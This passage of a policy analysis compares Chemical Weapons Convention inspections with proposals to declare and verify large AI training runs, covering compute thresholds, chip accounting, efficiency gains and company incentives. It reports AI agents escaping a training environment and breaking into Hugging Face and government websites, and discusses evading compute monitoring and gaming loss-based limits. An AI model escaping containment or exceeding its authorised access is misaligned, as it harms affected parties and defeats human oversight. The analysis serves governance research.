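Dallafior told staff that the OPCW would pause operational activities in December and that the destruction work in Syria was at risk. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported that she also warned operations could stop from 1 January 2027. A long pause would presumably affect industry inspections as well, after the OPCW had spent several years trying to restore their number. Unpaid American dues threatened to stop inspections in 2026, whereas senators in April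 1997 had argued over whether inspectors would intrude too far into American factories.

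## A test case for AI: declaring and inspecting large training runs

AI companies train a model using thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest training runs have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so several laws and proposed treaties use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

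In August 2026 Daley described a possible agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare training runs above a set threshold in advance, and undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be illegal. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A secretariat governed jointly by the two countries would compare the records with lists of chips and request managed access to a site if something looked wrong.

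The agreement is meant to warn each government about what the other is doing, while letting both countries keep building more capable models. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to reveal its position. Daley uses the two-country version to study the problem, and expects that a real system would need other countries that host chips and data centres to take part.

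The table compares this agreement with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Chemical Weapons Convention | AI agreement | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Bans toxic chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes | Bans only undeclared or unmonitored large runs | Poor |
| Grades chemicals by danger and civilian use | Grades training runs by size | Partial |
| Companies declare plants and quantities | Companies declare runs and record chip use | Good |
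| Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on suspicion | Continuous records, and site visits on suspicion | Partial |
| Managed access and limits on what inspectors take away | Managed access and tools that reveal only compliance | Promising but unproven |
| Exempts small quantities | Exempts runs below the threshold | Good at first |

### A ban by purpose

Daley's agreement has no equivalent of the Convention's general purpose criterion, so a company could train a model of any size for any purpose as long as it declared the run and accepted monitoring.

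Negotiators could add a rule about purposes, but compliance would be hard to check. The quantity of a chemical can cast doubt on its stated purpose, whereas almost any amount of compute is consistent with a peaceful purpose, because a company can truthfully say that it wants a better product to sell.

A rule about purposes would also miss harm that nobody intends. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists among the most worrying risks an AI system that escapes human control and pursues goals its developers did not choose, which could happen even if the developers' purposes were peaceful.

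### Thresholds instead of Schedules

Some AI proposals set levels for training runs that resemble the Schedules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review, compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds for total training compute. Two of those four would require licences or monitoring for runs above 10²⁵ operations and prohibit runs above 10²⁷.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training but keep today's AI applications available. The draft would regulate training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴.

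The highest compute threshold among these proposed bans is 1,000 times the lowest. The negotiators in Geneva also had to choose thresholds, but they knew which chemicals armies had used as weapons and roughly the amount of each that industry needed. There is no similar record of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The Schedules also account for civilian use, which a compute threshold cannot do. A threshold would treat two training runs of 10²⁶ operations the same even if one produced a model for forecasting weather and the other a model for finding weaknesses in computer networks.

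### Declarations and missing computing time

Declarations are easier to apply to AI. Companies that handle Schedule 2 chemicals already forecast their work for the coming year. An AI company also knows about a large training run well in advance, because it has to reserve the chips.

Inspectors could also adapt the mass balance they use at chemical plants:

number of chips × hours = training + serving customers + other work + idle time

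Suppose a data centre has 100,000 advanced chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company records 30 million chip-hours for training, 38 million for answering customers' requests and 2 million for repairs and idle time, leaving 2 million unaccounted for. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for the widely used Nvidia H100, the missing chip-hours could have supplied about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below a declaration threshold of 10²⁶, so this gap could not hide a run that should have been declared.

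Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose similar records. Each company would log all its computing time by type of work, submit to audits and publish a summary. They concede that their basic method would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. At the data centre in the example, 6 per cent of a year's computing time would allow about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

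The balance works only if inspectors know how many chips there are and what they were used for. A chemist can test whether a drum contains thiodiglycol, but an hour of computing leaves no substance to sample. Software can partly replace sampling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators cooperated in those cases, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators trying to mislead them.

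### Inspections

An inspector at an ink factory can look for Schedule 1 chemicals, which should not be there. A data centre contains nothing equivalent, because the same chips can run a permitted job or a prohibited one. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories and AI developers as well as data centres. At a developer's offices, inspectors could interview staff, audit training records and perhaps review code. The researchers caution that visits to data centres would probably not reveal an unauthorised run unless the chips logged their activity.

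Under Daley's agreement, the secretariat would seek access to a site when evidence suggested a violation. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention also respond to suspected violations, but one government must openly accuse another before they can begin. Having the secretariat request access could avoid this weakness.

A joint secretariat would be unusual for two rival powers. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Under treaties between two countries, each side's own inspectors checked the other side in 95 per cent of cases. Under treaties with many members, international organisations supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. The OPCW is therefore a more natural model for a broad treaty than for the American–Chinese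 agreement that Daley describes.

### Protecting secrets

Records of chip use could reveal more than whether a country has kept its promise. Daley warns that a rival might learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national security work. A series of reports could also show how often a company runs experiments. The country receiving the data could store it and analyse it later with better AI.

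The restricted mode on the OPCW's sampling instruments partly solves the same problem by reporting only matches with known chemicals. Daley wants similar tools for AI that would show whether a country is complying and reveal little else, and would let the inspected country check what they had collected and passed on. Researchers have tested ways of limiting disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such tools would work against a hostile government across a whole monitoring system.

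Daley expects the conflict between secrecy and verification to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain and gives the other side's domestic critics grounds to demand more intrusive checks. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

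### Exemptions

A compute threshold automatically exempts most AI developers. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that this spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, and recommends using the threshold as a filter to select cases for further scrutiny. The Convention's tonnage thresholds work in much the same way.

Daley's agreement also exempts everything after training, however much computing it takes. The Convention similarly does not require factories that buy phosgene to declare it, but those factories use the phosgene up, whereas a finished AI model remains available for any number of other uses.

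### Why compute is easier to count than chemicals

In some ways AI is better suited to inspections than chemistry, because it depends on far fewer factories. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made advanced chips in 2023, and that three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated production of the most advanced ones. A registry could assign each chip an ID when it left the factory and record where it went.

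Chips also last, unlike the chemicals a factory uses up, so inspectors could count the same chips every year and ask about any that had disappeared.

Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that governments could look for undeclared ones in another country through satellite images, heat, power use, customs records and financial transactions. A government can use all of these without that country's permission.

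Only a few companies train the largest models, so a secretariat could know each of them well, and their engineers could help design the checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company divides its compute between activities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such access could teach companies and inspectors some of what chemical firms learned from hosting trial inspections before 1992.

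Daley recommends joint tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing and developed methods that later became part of the 1996 test ban treaty, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles.

Governments have already used compute thresholds in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report large runs, until the government revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari found that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check them, which is the job inspectors do at chemical plants.

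### What the proposals take from the OPCW

In an early comparison, Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined the OPCW alongside nuclear, biological and export-control agreements. They noted that the OPCW's Executive Council reserves some seats in each region for countries with the most advanced chemical industries. An AI organisation could do the same for leading AI powers. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so it is hard to accept their claim that the OPCW's authority to carry them out plays a crucial role in its effectiveness.

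*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) borrows more of the chemical design. It treats compute much as the Convention treats a precursor, as an ingredient that may be easier to control than the finished product. Governments would register chips, limit their production, require declarations from data centres and allow challenge inspections. The plan is meant to make it possible to stop dangerous training runs altogether, which makes it much stricter than Daley's.

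They would also build enforcement into the chips, which could slow down or stop working if their operator broke the rules. The OPCW has no comparable power over a chemical plant. Countries that import chips might see this as a threat, because the United States and a few other chip-producing countries would be able to disable the importers' computers. The paper also seems to overstate how well the chemical model works. It concludes that the OPCW's system makes weapons programmes difficult to hide, but Syria's former government hid part of one for years.

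Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, whose main work would be continuous monitoring. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. It would inspect the most important sites routinely, and would also send inspectors when the data looked unusual or a member asked. An automatic trigger could start a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

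The trigger addresses a weakness in the chemical treaty, but it needs reliable data. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. If false alarms were frequent, governments would soon object to the inspections. A trigger also cannot force a government to admit inspectors.

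Staffing could also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits their employment to seven years.

The technology for a full inspection system is also incomplete. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-related mechanisms, from billing records to chips that count their own operations. Governments could already use cloud records, power monitoring and physical inspections. The tools that would matter most for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, still need research. Counters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. By then chip production may have spread to more countries,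 which Ansari suggests could happen between 2032 and 2036. That would make it harder to require the counters in every new chip.

Even a reliable finding would not guarantee a response. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that both the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, depend on governments and the United Nations Security Council to enforce their rules. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions. Daley therefore wants the two countries to agree on penalties in advance, such as closer inspections or loss of access to each other's markets.

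### One model with many uses

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model's abilities were dangerous, which is much harder than testing for a banned substance.

Most of the chemical treaty's industry inspections also concern plants that make lawful products, so the comparison with sarin makes the treaty look simpler than it is. AI is still harder to inspect, because lawful use doesn't use up a model. Phosgene that has been made into plastic is no longer available for an attack, so an inspector who traces it to a lawful use has some reassurance. The same AI model can help both a doctor and an attacker, and an inspector who learns that a hospital uses it still doesn't know who else does.

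Daley's agreement partly avoids this problem because the secretariat would only have to know that a large run is taking place, not decide whether the model is peaceful. But this also limits what the agreement can do, since a government could declare a run, complete it lawfully and then use the model in an attack.

### Copies and changes after training

A finished model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. OPCW inspectors could confirm the destruction of a declared stockpile, but an inspector who watched a company delete a model could not be sure that no copy remained. The largest files may run to terabytes, which could make theft somewhat easier to notice, but that would not help once a company had published its model for anyone to download.

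Timing therefore matters more than it does at a chemical plant. An OPCW inspector who discovers a discrepancy in last year's thiodiglycol records may still find the missing chemical, but if monitors detect an illegal training run after it ends, copies of the model may already exist in many places. Daley concludes that monitoring must happen during the run to provide any warning.

Dangerous abilities can also appear after the main training run. Developers often give a finished model extra training, called fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, or less than 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁶. Models can also perform better without new training when they use more computing time on each question. An agreement that covered only large training runs would miss both kinds of improvement. Scher and colleagues try to cover the first with a separate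 limit of 10²³ operations on later training.

### The shrinking training run

Chemistry sets the minimum amount of precursor needed to make a given amount of a chemical weapon. A tonne of thiodiglycol can yield no more mustard gas today than it could in 1993, so a threshold in tonnes still corresponds to the same maximum amount of mustard gas. With a fixed compute threshold, increasingly capable models can fall below the limit, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

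Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined scores from many tests into a single measure of ability, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. Better methods added another 0.297 points a year to leading models, over and above the effect of compute. The yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of ability was therefore:

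e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ ÷ 6ⁿ operations after *n* years. The table shows how long the run would take at the data centre in the earlier example, and on 16 of the same chips. Scher and colleagues would allow roughly 16 of these chips in an unmonitored facility.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
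|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | About 500 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | About 80 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 14 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3 hours | 2 years |

After two years, the 2 million chip-hours missing from the data centre's records would be enough to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The training run could also finish before inspectors arrived, since the OPCW gives a Schedule 2 site at least 48 hours' notice.

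These figures are uncertain. Across the three families of models, estimates of the yearly reduction ranged from none to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the improvement at twofold to sixfold a year. At twofold, the run would still need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. The calculation also assumes that the methods work equally well at every scale and that everyone can use them, although companies keep some of them secret.

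At the same time, the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold may therefore cover more and more runs by leading companies but miss later models as capable as those it originally covered.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that this is already a practical problem. In December 2026 the company's chief science officer said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An agreement with a 10²⁶ threshold would have missed these models, which included some of the most capable available when they came out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that such a threshold alone could miss powerful models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

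*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. The disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶. If only those are dangerous, a threshold near that level could still be useful for a while.

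An agreement to stop training larger models would also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project in one country needs less time to catch up with the most advanced existing models, so the other country has less time to respond. In one example, the conditions for cooperation held for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the paper's assumptions, but the analysis suggests that monitors would have to work faster as an agreement aged.

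### Adjusting the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could meet regularly to review the threshold, guided by tests of what models can do. If a new model matched an older one's results using a tenth of the compute, the panel would know that the threshold had to fall.

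Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the level it had previously supported as a starting point. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. States Parties took about 20 months to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, long enough for efficiency to improve about twentyfold at that rate. An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure for changing its threshold, but in a two-country agreement either government could block a change.

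The threshold could instead fall automatically each year, but estimates of progress vary too widely to provide a safe formula. Each reduction would also bring more companies, and eventually universities, under the agreement. At some point there would be too many runs to monitor closely, and the agreement would lose the advantage of dealing with only a few developers.

### Testing abilities instead of compute

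Governments could avoid the threshold problem by testing what a model can do. Such tests would catch an efficient model that used little compute and address the danger more directly. McCandlish argues that rules should consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a training run.

However, inspectors can test a model only after it has been at least partly trained, and they need access to it, which threatens secrets more than counting chips does. Al Ramiah and colleagues also object that tests check for known dangers and may miss unexpected ones. They would leave a wide safety margin until the tests improve.

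Another possible measure is how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's results, but pointed out that the measure reflects only the first stage of training, not the second, when developers teach the model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

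Tests are more useful alongside a compute threshold than in place of one. The threshold could determine which runs monitors watch, much as declared tonnage determines which plants the OPCW may visit, and the tests could show what safeguards a finished model needs. But a model trained below the threshold would go untested unless its developer volunteered it or someone reported it.

### Banning harmful uses alone

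Governments could also leave training unrestricted and ban particular uses of AI, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids. Such a ban is the closest AI equivalent to the general purpose criterion. It would apply to every model, however little compute its training used, and governments would not need to choose a threshold or inspect data centres.

A ban on use alone would have the same weakness as the Geneva Protocol, which did not restrict production. Each country would still have reason to fear the other's next model and to rush to build its own. Violations would become known only after an attack, and investigators might struggle to prove who was responsible. The ban would also not address a system that caused harm without anyone ordering it to.

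## Whether AI companies have the reasons chemical companies had

A ban that covered only harmful uses would suit most AI developers, because they could keep improving the models they sell, but a limit on training would affect their main product. Chemical companies did not face this problem with the Convention, because weapons had always been a tiny part of their business and American firms had stopped making them by 1978.

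### The stake in the main product

AI companies compete largely by making more capable models than their rivals, so a company finds it hard to accept a limit on capability when its rivals have not. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before its models reached a given level of ability. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) reports that a new version of the policy in February 2026 replaced this commitment with non-binding public goals. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

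In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause delayed OpenAI's central work, whereas Occidental gave up one military order when it refused to supply the US Army in 1990.

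Bans on particular uses would burden developers much less. Anthropic has advertised for a specialist to help prevent its Claude models from assisting with chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. No law required either company to do this, which suggests that they could accept a legal ban on such help. Few paying customers want help making a nerve agent. The main burden would arise if developers had to refuse legitimate questions from chemists or security researchers in order to block dangerous ones.

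A duty to declare training runs and admit inspectors falls between these two. The Convention never capped how much phosgene or thiodiglycol a company could make for peaceful purposes. Its closest AI equivalent, like Daley's agreement, would let companies train models of any size as long as they reported them.

Some AI executives have asked for more than that. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five elements for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Three of them resemble duties that chemical firms accepted: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the company. The other two, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a slower pace for the most advanced models, go beyond anything the Convention requires of companies that make ordinary commercial chemicals. Amodei still rejects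 a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

These executives fear losing control of their own product, a motive that chemical companies lacked. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no company understands and monitors its models well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. If that fear is sincere, it could make up for some of the commercial loss, but a company that doubts the danger would see only the commercial loss.

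### Reputation

Surveys generally find more Americans concerned about AI than excited by it. This unease gives each company only a weak reason to change, since a company can gain customers even if its industry is unpopular. By contrast, the students who protested against napalm in the 1960s targeted a particular company.

The companies' own accidents are more like the scandals that hurt Monsanto and Union Carbide. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar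 but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

So far the AI incidents have done far less harm than the chemical ones. Amodei notes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Bhopal killed thousands of people, and veterans sickened by Agent Orange sued its manufacturers. The AI incidents have produced no comparable group of victims to keep the issue in court and in the news for years.

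But they concern the companies' central technology. Monsanto could stop making herbicides for the military and carry on with the rest of its business, but OpenAI cannot give up agents so easily. This makes outside checks more valuable to an AI company that wants to regain trust, and any remedy more expensive.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. After a disaster on that scale, governments might write strict rules with little input from the companies, so an executive who expects one has a reason to support moderate rules now.

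Employees are another source of pressure. Protesters targeted Dow's recruiters on campus because companies need to hire good graduates, and AI companies compete even harder for a small number of researchers. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. He runs Anthropic, so his account is not independent, but staff elsewhere have also shown that they care. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help plan a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

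AI companies have so far answered public concern mostly with promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September 2026. Görgen objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The chemical industry's 1989 pledge in Canberra was not binding either, but governments were already negotiating a binding treaty.

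### The exchange over limits

Chemical companies became seriously involved in the Geneva talks when a treaty began to look likely, because they wanted to influence it. AI companies have begun proposing limits even though no such talks exist yet.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal figures on how well its models predict text, and suggested that companies use this measure in shared safety standards. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its average error is called the loss, and perplexity expresses the same thing in another form:

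perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better.

Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal on this measure. They want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

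Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. The Convention specifies all three for chemicals. Its Verification Annex sets the thresholds and the rules for OPCW inspections, and its main text sets out what happens when a State Party does not comply.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He offered to work on shared measures but saw three problems with relying on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in detail. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table compares four OpenAI models using a combined ability score from Anthropic.

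| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that developers could cheat the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. They would give up almost nothing by doing this. His last objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its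 ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Expertise or self-interest

The exchange supports the view that companies bring knowledge governments need. Only OpenAI had its figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, welcoming the disclosure. He also called on Anthropic to publish its own scores and explain any objections, and Kaplan did both four days later. The two rivals exposed a serious defect in a possible rule before any government adopted it. Trial inspections served a similar purpose for the chemical treaty.

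Critics reply that companies are writing rules for themselves. The choice of measure helps decide which company a limit stops first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would be subject to that limit. There is no sign that either chose its measure to hurt the other, but neither is a neutral adviser. The political activity of OpenAI's executives also complicates its position. In April, Fortune (2026) reported criticism of their role in Leading the Future, a campaign group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry and whose major donors include Brockman.

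The strongest evidence for the critics is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers when *Politico* published it in October 2026. According to *Politico*'s summary, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's outline the following month included speed limits, though it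 is not clear that the criticism prompted them.

Chemical companies were self-interested too, and they got strong confidentiality rules out of the talks. But they were advising diplomats from about 40 countries, who could refuse their requests and did reject part of the industry's 1991 proposal on which plants to inspect. The inspectors also work for the OPCW, not the industry. AI companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them help decide how to measure a model's ability, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the limit or who enforces it. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept this in principle, since Amodei wants legislation and OpenAI's post leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

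### What could replace the trade penalties

In 1997 American exporters had a financial reason to support ratification, because members of the Convention would soon stop trading in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. An AI agreement could in theory create a similar incentive by restricting outside countries' access to chips, cloud computing or members' markets.

Chips look like the strongest of these, since so few companies make the advanced ones. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Amodei wants it to keep those export controls while it seeks a safety agreement with China. A penalty that a country already faces gives it no new reason to join. Members could offer to relax the controls for countries that joined and accepted inspections, but this would give up the advantage Amodei wants to protect. The chemical negotiators had the same dispute with developing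 countries, which wanted membership to end export controls.

Cloud services would give members power over non-member countries that lack large data centres. If members' cloud companies refused to rent large amounts of computing power to customers there, those customers could not easily train advanced models. The refusal would matter much less to China, which has its own cloud industry.

Loss of markets would be the closest match to the chemical penalties. If members refused to buy AI services from companies based in non-member countries, those companies would have a reason to lobby their governments to join. Daley also suggests suspending market access, but to punish members that break the rules.

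Such a threat would be hard to use against the United States. In 1997 Germany, Britain and Japan were already committed to the Convention, and their chemical industries could replace many American products. Countries that shut out American AI today would lose many of the most capable models. The penalties might therefore persuade smaller countries to join but have little effect on the two governments whose participation matters most.

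Freely downloadable models weaken all of these penalties. An Egyptian ink maker that loses its thiodiglycol supplier will run out of the chemical, but an Egyptian company can keep using a model indefinitely once it has downloaded it. OpenAI expects open models from around the world to come closer to the current best ones and to become widely available. As they improve, a non-member would lose less by being cut off.

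Members could forbid their own companies to publish the most capable models, but they could not recall copies already downloaded, and developers in non-member countries could publish replacements. Those developers might even gain from the ban, because customers who wanted a free model would have fewer places to get one. Withholding chips would still have some value as a penalty, since a country needs them to serve a downloaded model to millions of people or to train a better one. But chip controls cannot stop a small group from running a model on a few machines.

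### Equal burdens

The two industries are most alike in their concern about competitors. In 1991 chemical companies asked for wider inspections partly so that their competitors would have to accept them too. OpenAI now argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and Amodei says coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. He adds that some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult and would need government support.

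Inspecting two chemical plants equally often leaves their owners in roughly the same competitive position. The comparison with AI is flawed because holding two AI companies to the same limit on how capable their models can be would change their positions. Suppose one company is a year ahead of another and both must stop at the leader's current level for 12 months. If the second company keeps improving at its usual rate, it will have caught up by the time the limit rises. A common limit therefore hurts the leader most, and the leader may prefer rules about testing and reporting, which let it stay ahead.

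This may be one reason why companies that agree on the need for shared rules still differ over their content. Sofi argues that the companies best able to design the rules also have the strongest incentive to avoid any that constrain them more than their rivals. He cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, which concluded that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believes collective action is the problem. When Amodei appealed to Congress in November 2026, his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

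### Model weights and training methods

AI companies have more to lose from a leak than most chemical firms had. Even if an inspector had worked out Dixie Chemical's process by looking at a reactor, a rival would still have needed a plant, staff and time to use it. An AI company's training methods are a similar kind of secret, but its model weights are worth more to a thief, because anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the finished product immediately. Drug companies had the same worry that inspectors might take a living bacterial strain, and it helped turn them against the biological protocol.

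Even so, some AI companies have offered outsiders more access than chemical firms ever did. OPCW inspectors stay at an ink factory for a few days at most. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have ongoing, employee-like access and to examine how the company trains its models as well as the results. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

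This willingness may not extend to international inspectors. A company can choose an evaluator it trusts, sign a contract and keep sensitive findings out of the public version of a report. Treaty inspectors might include citizens of a rival power. An AI agreement would need protections at least as strong as the Convention's. Inspectors who only had to confirm how a company used its chips might never need access to the weights.

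### Smaller developers

Small chemical firms complained in 1997 that large firms could handle the paperwork and might welcome rules that held back competitors. AI companies face the same suspicion. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of using regulation for its own benefit.

The leaked bill tried to spare smaller developers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes two tests in the draft, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million. The Convention has no revenue test. Its thresholds are set in tonnes, so a firm as small as Dixie could fall under the same rules as a very large one, and a revenue test would have protected it.

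It would also leave a gap, because a new company with rich investors can train a dangerous model before it has any sales, and might pose as great a risk as an established one. A treaty based on compute alone would cover that company. But as training becomes more efficient and governments lower the compute threshold to keep up, the treaty would also reach more firms without large legal departments.

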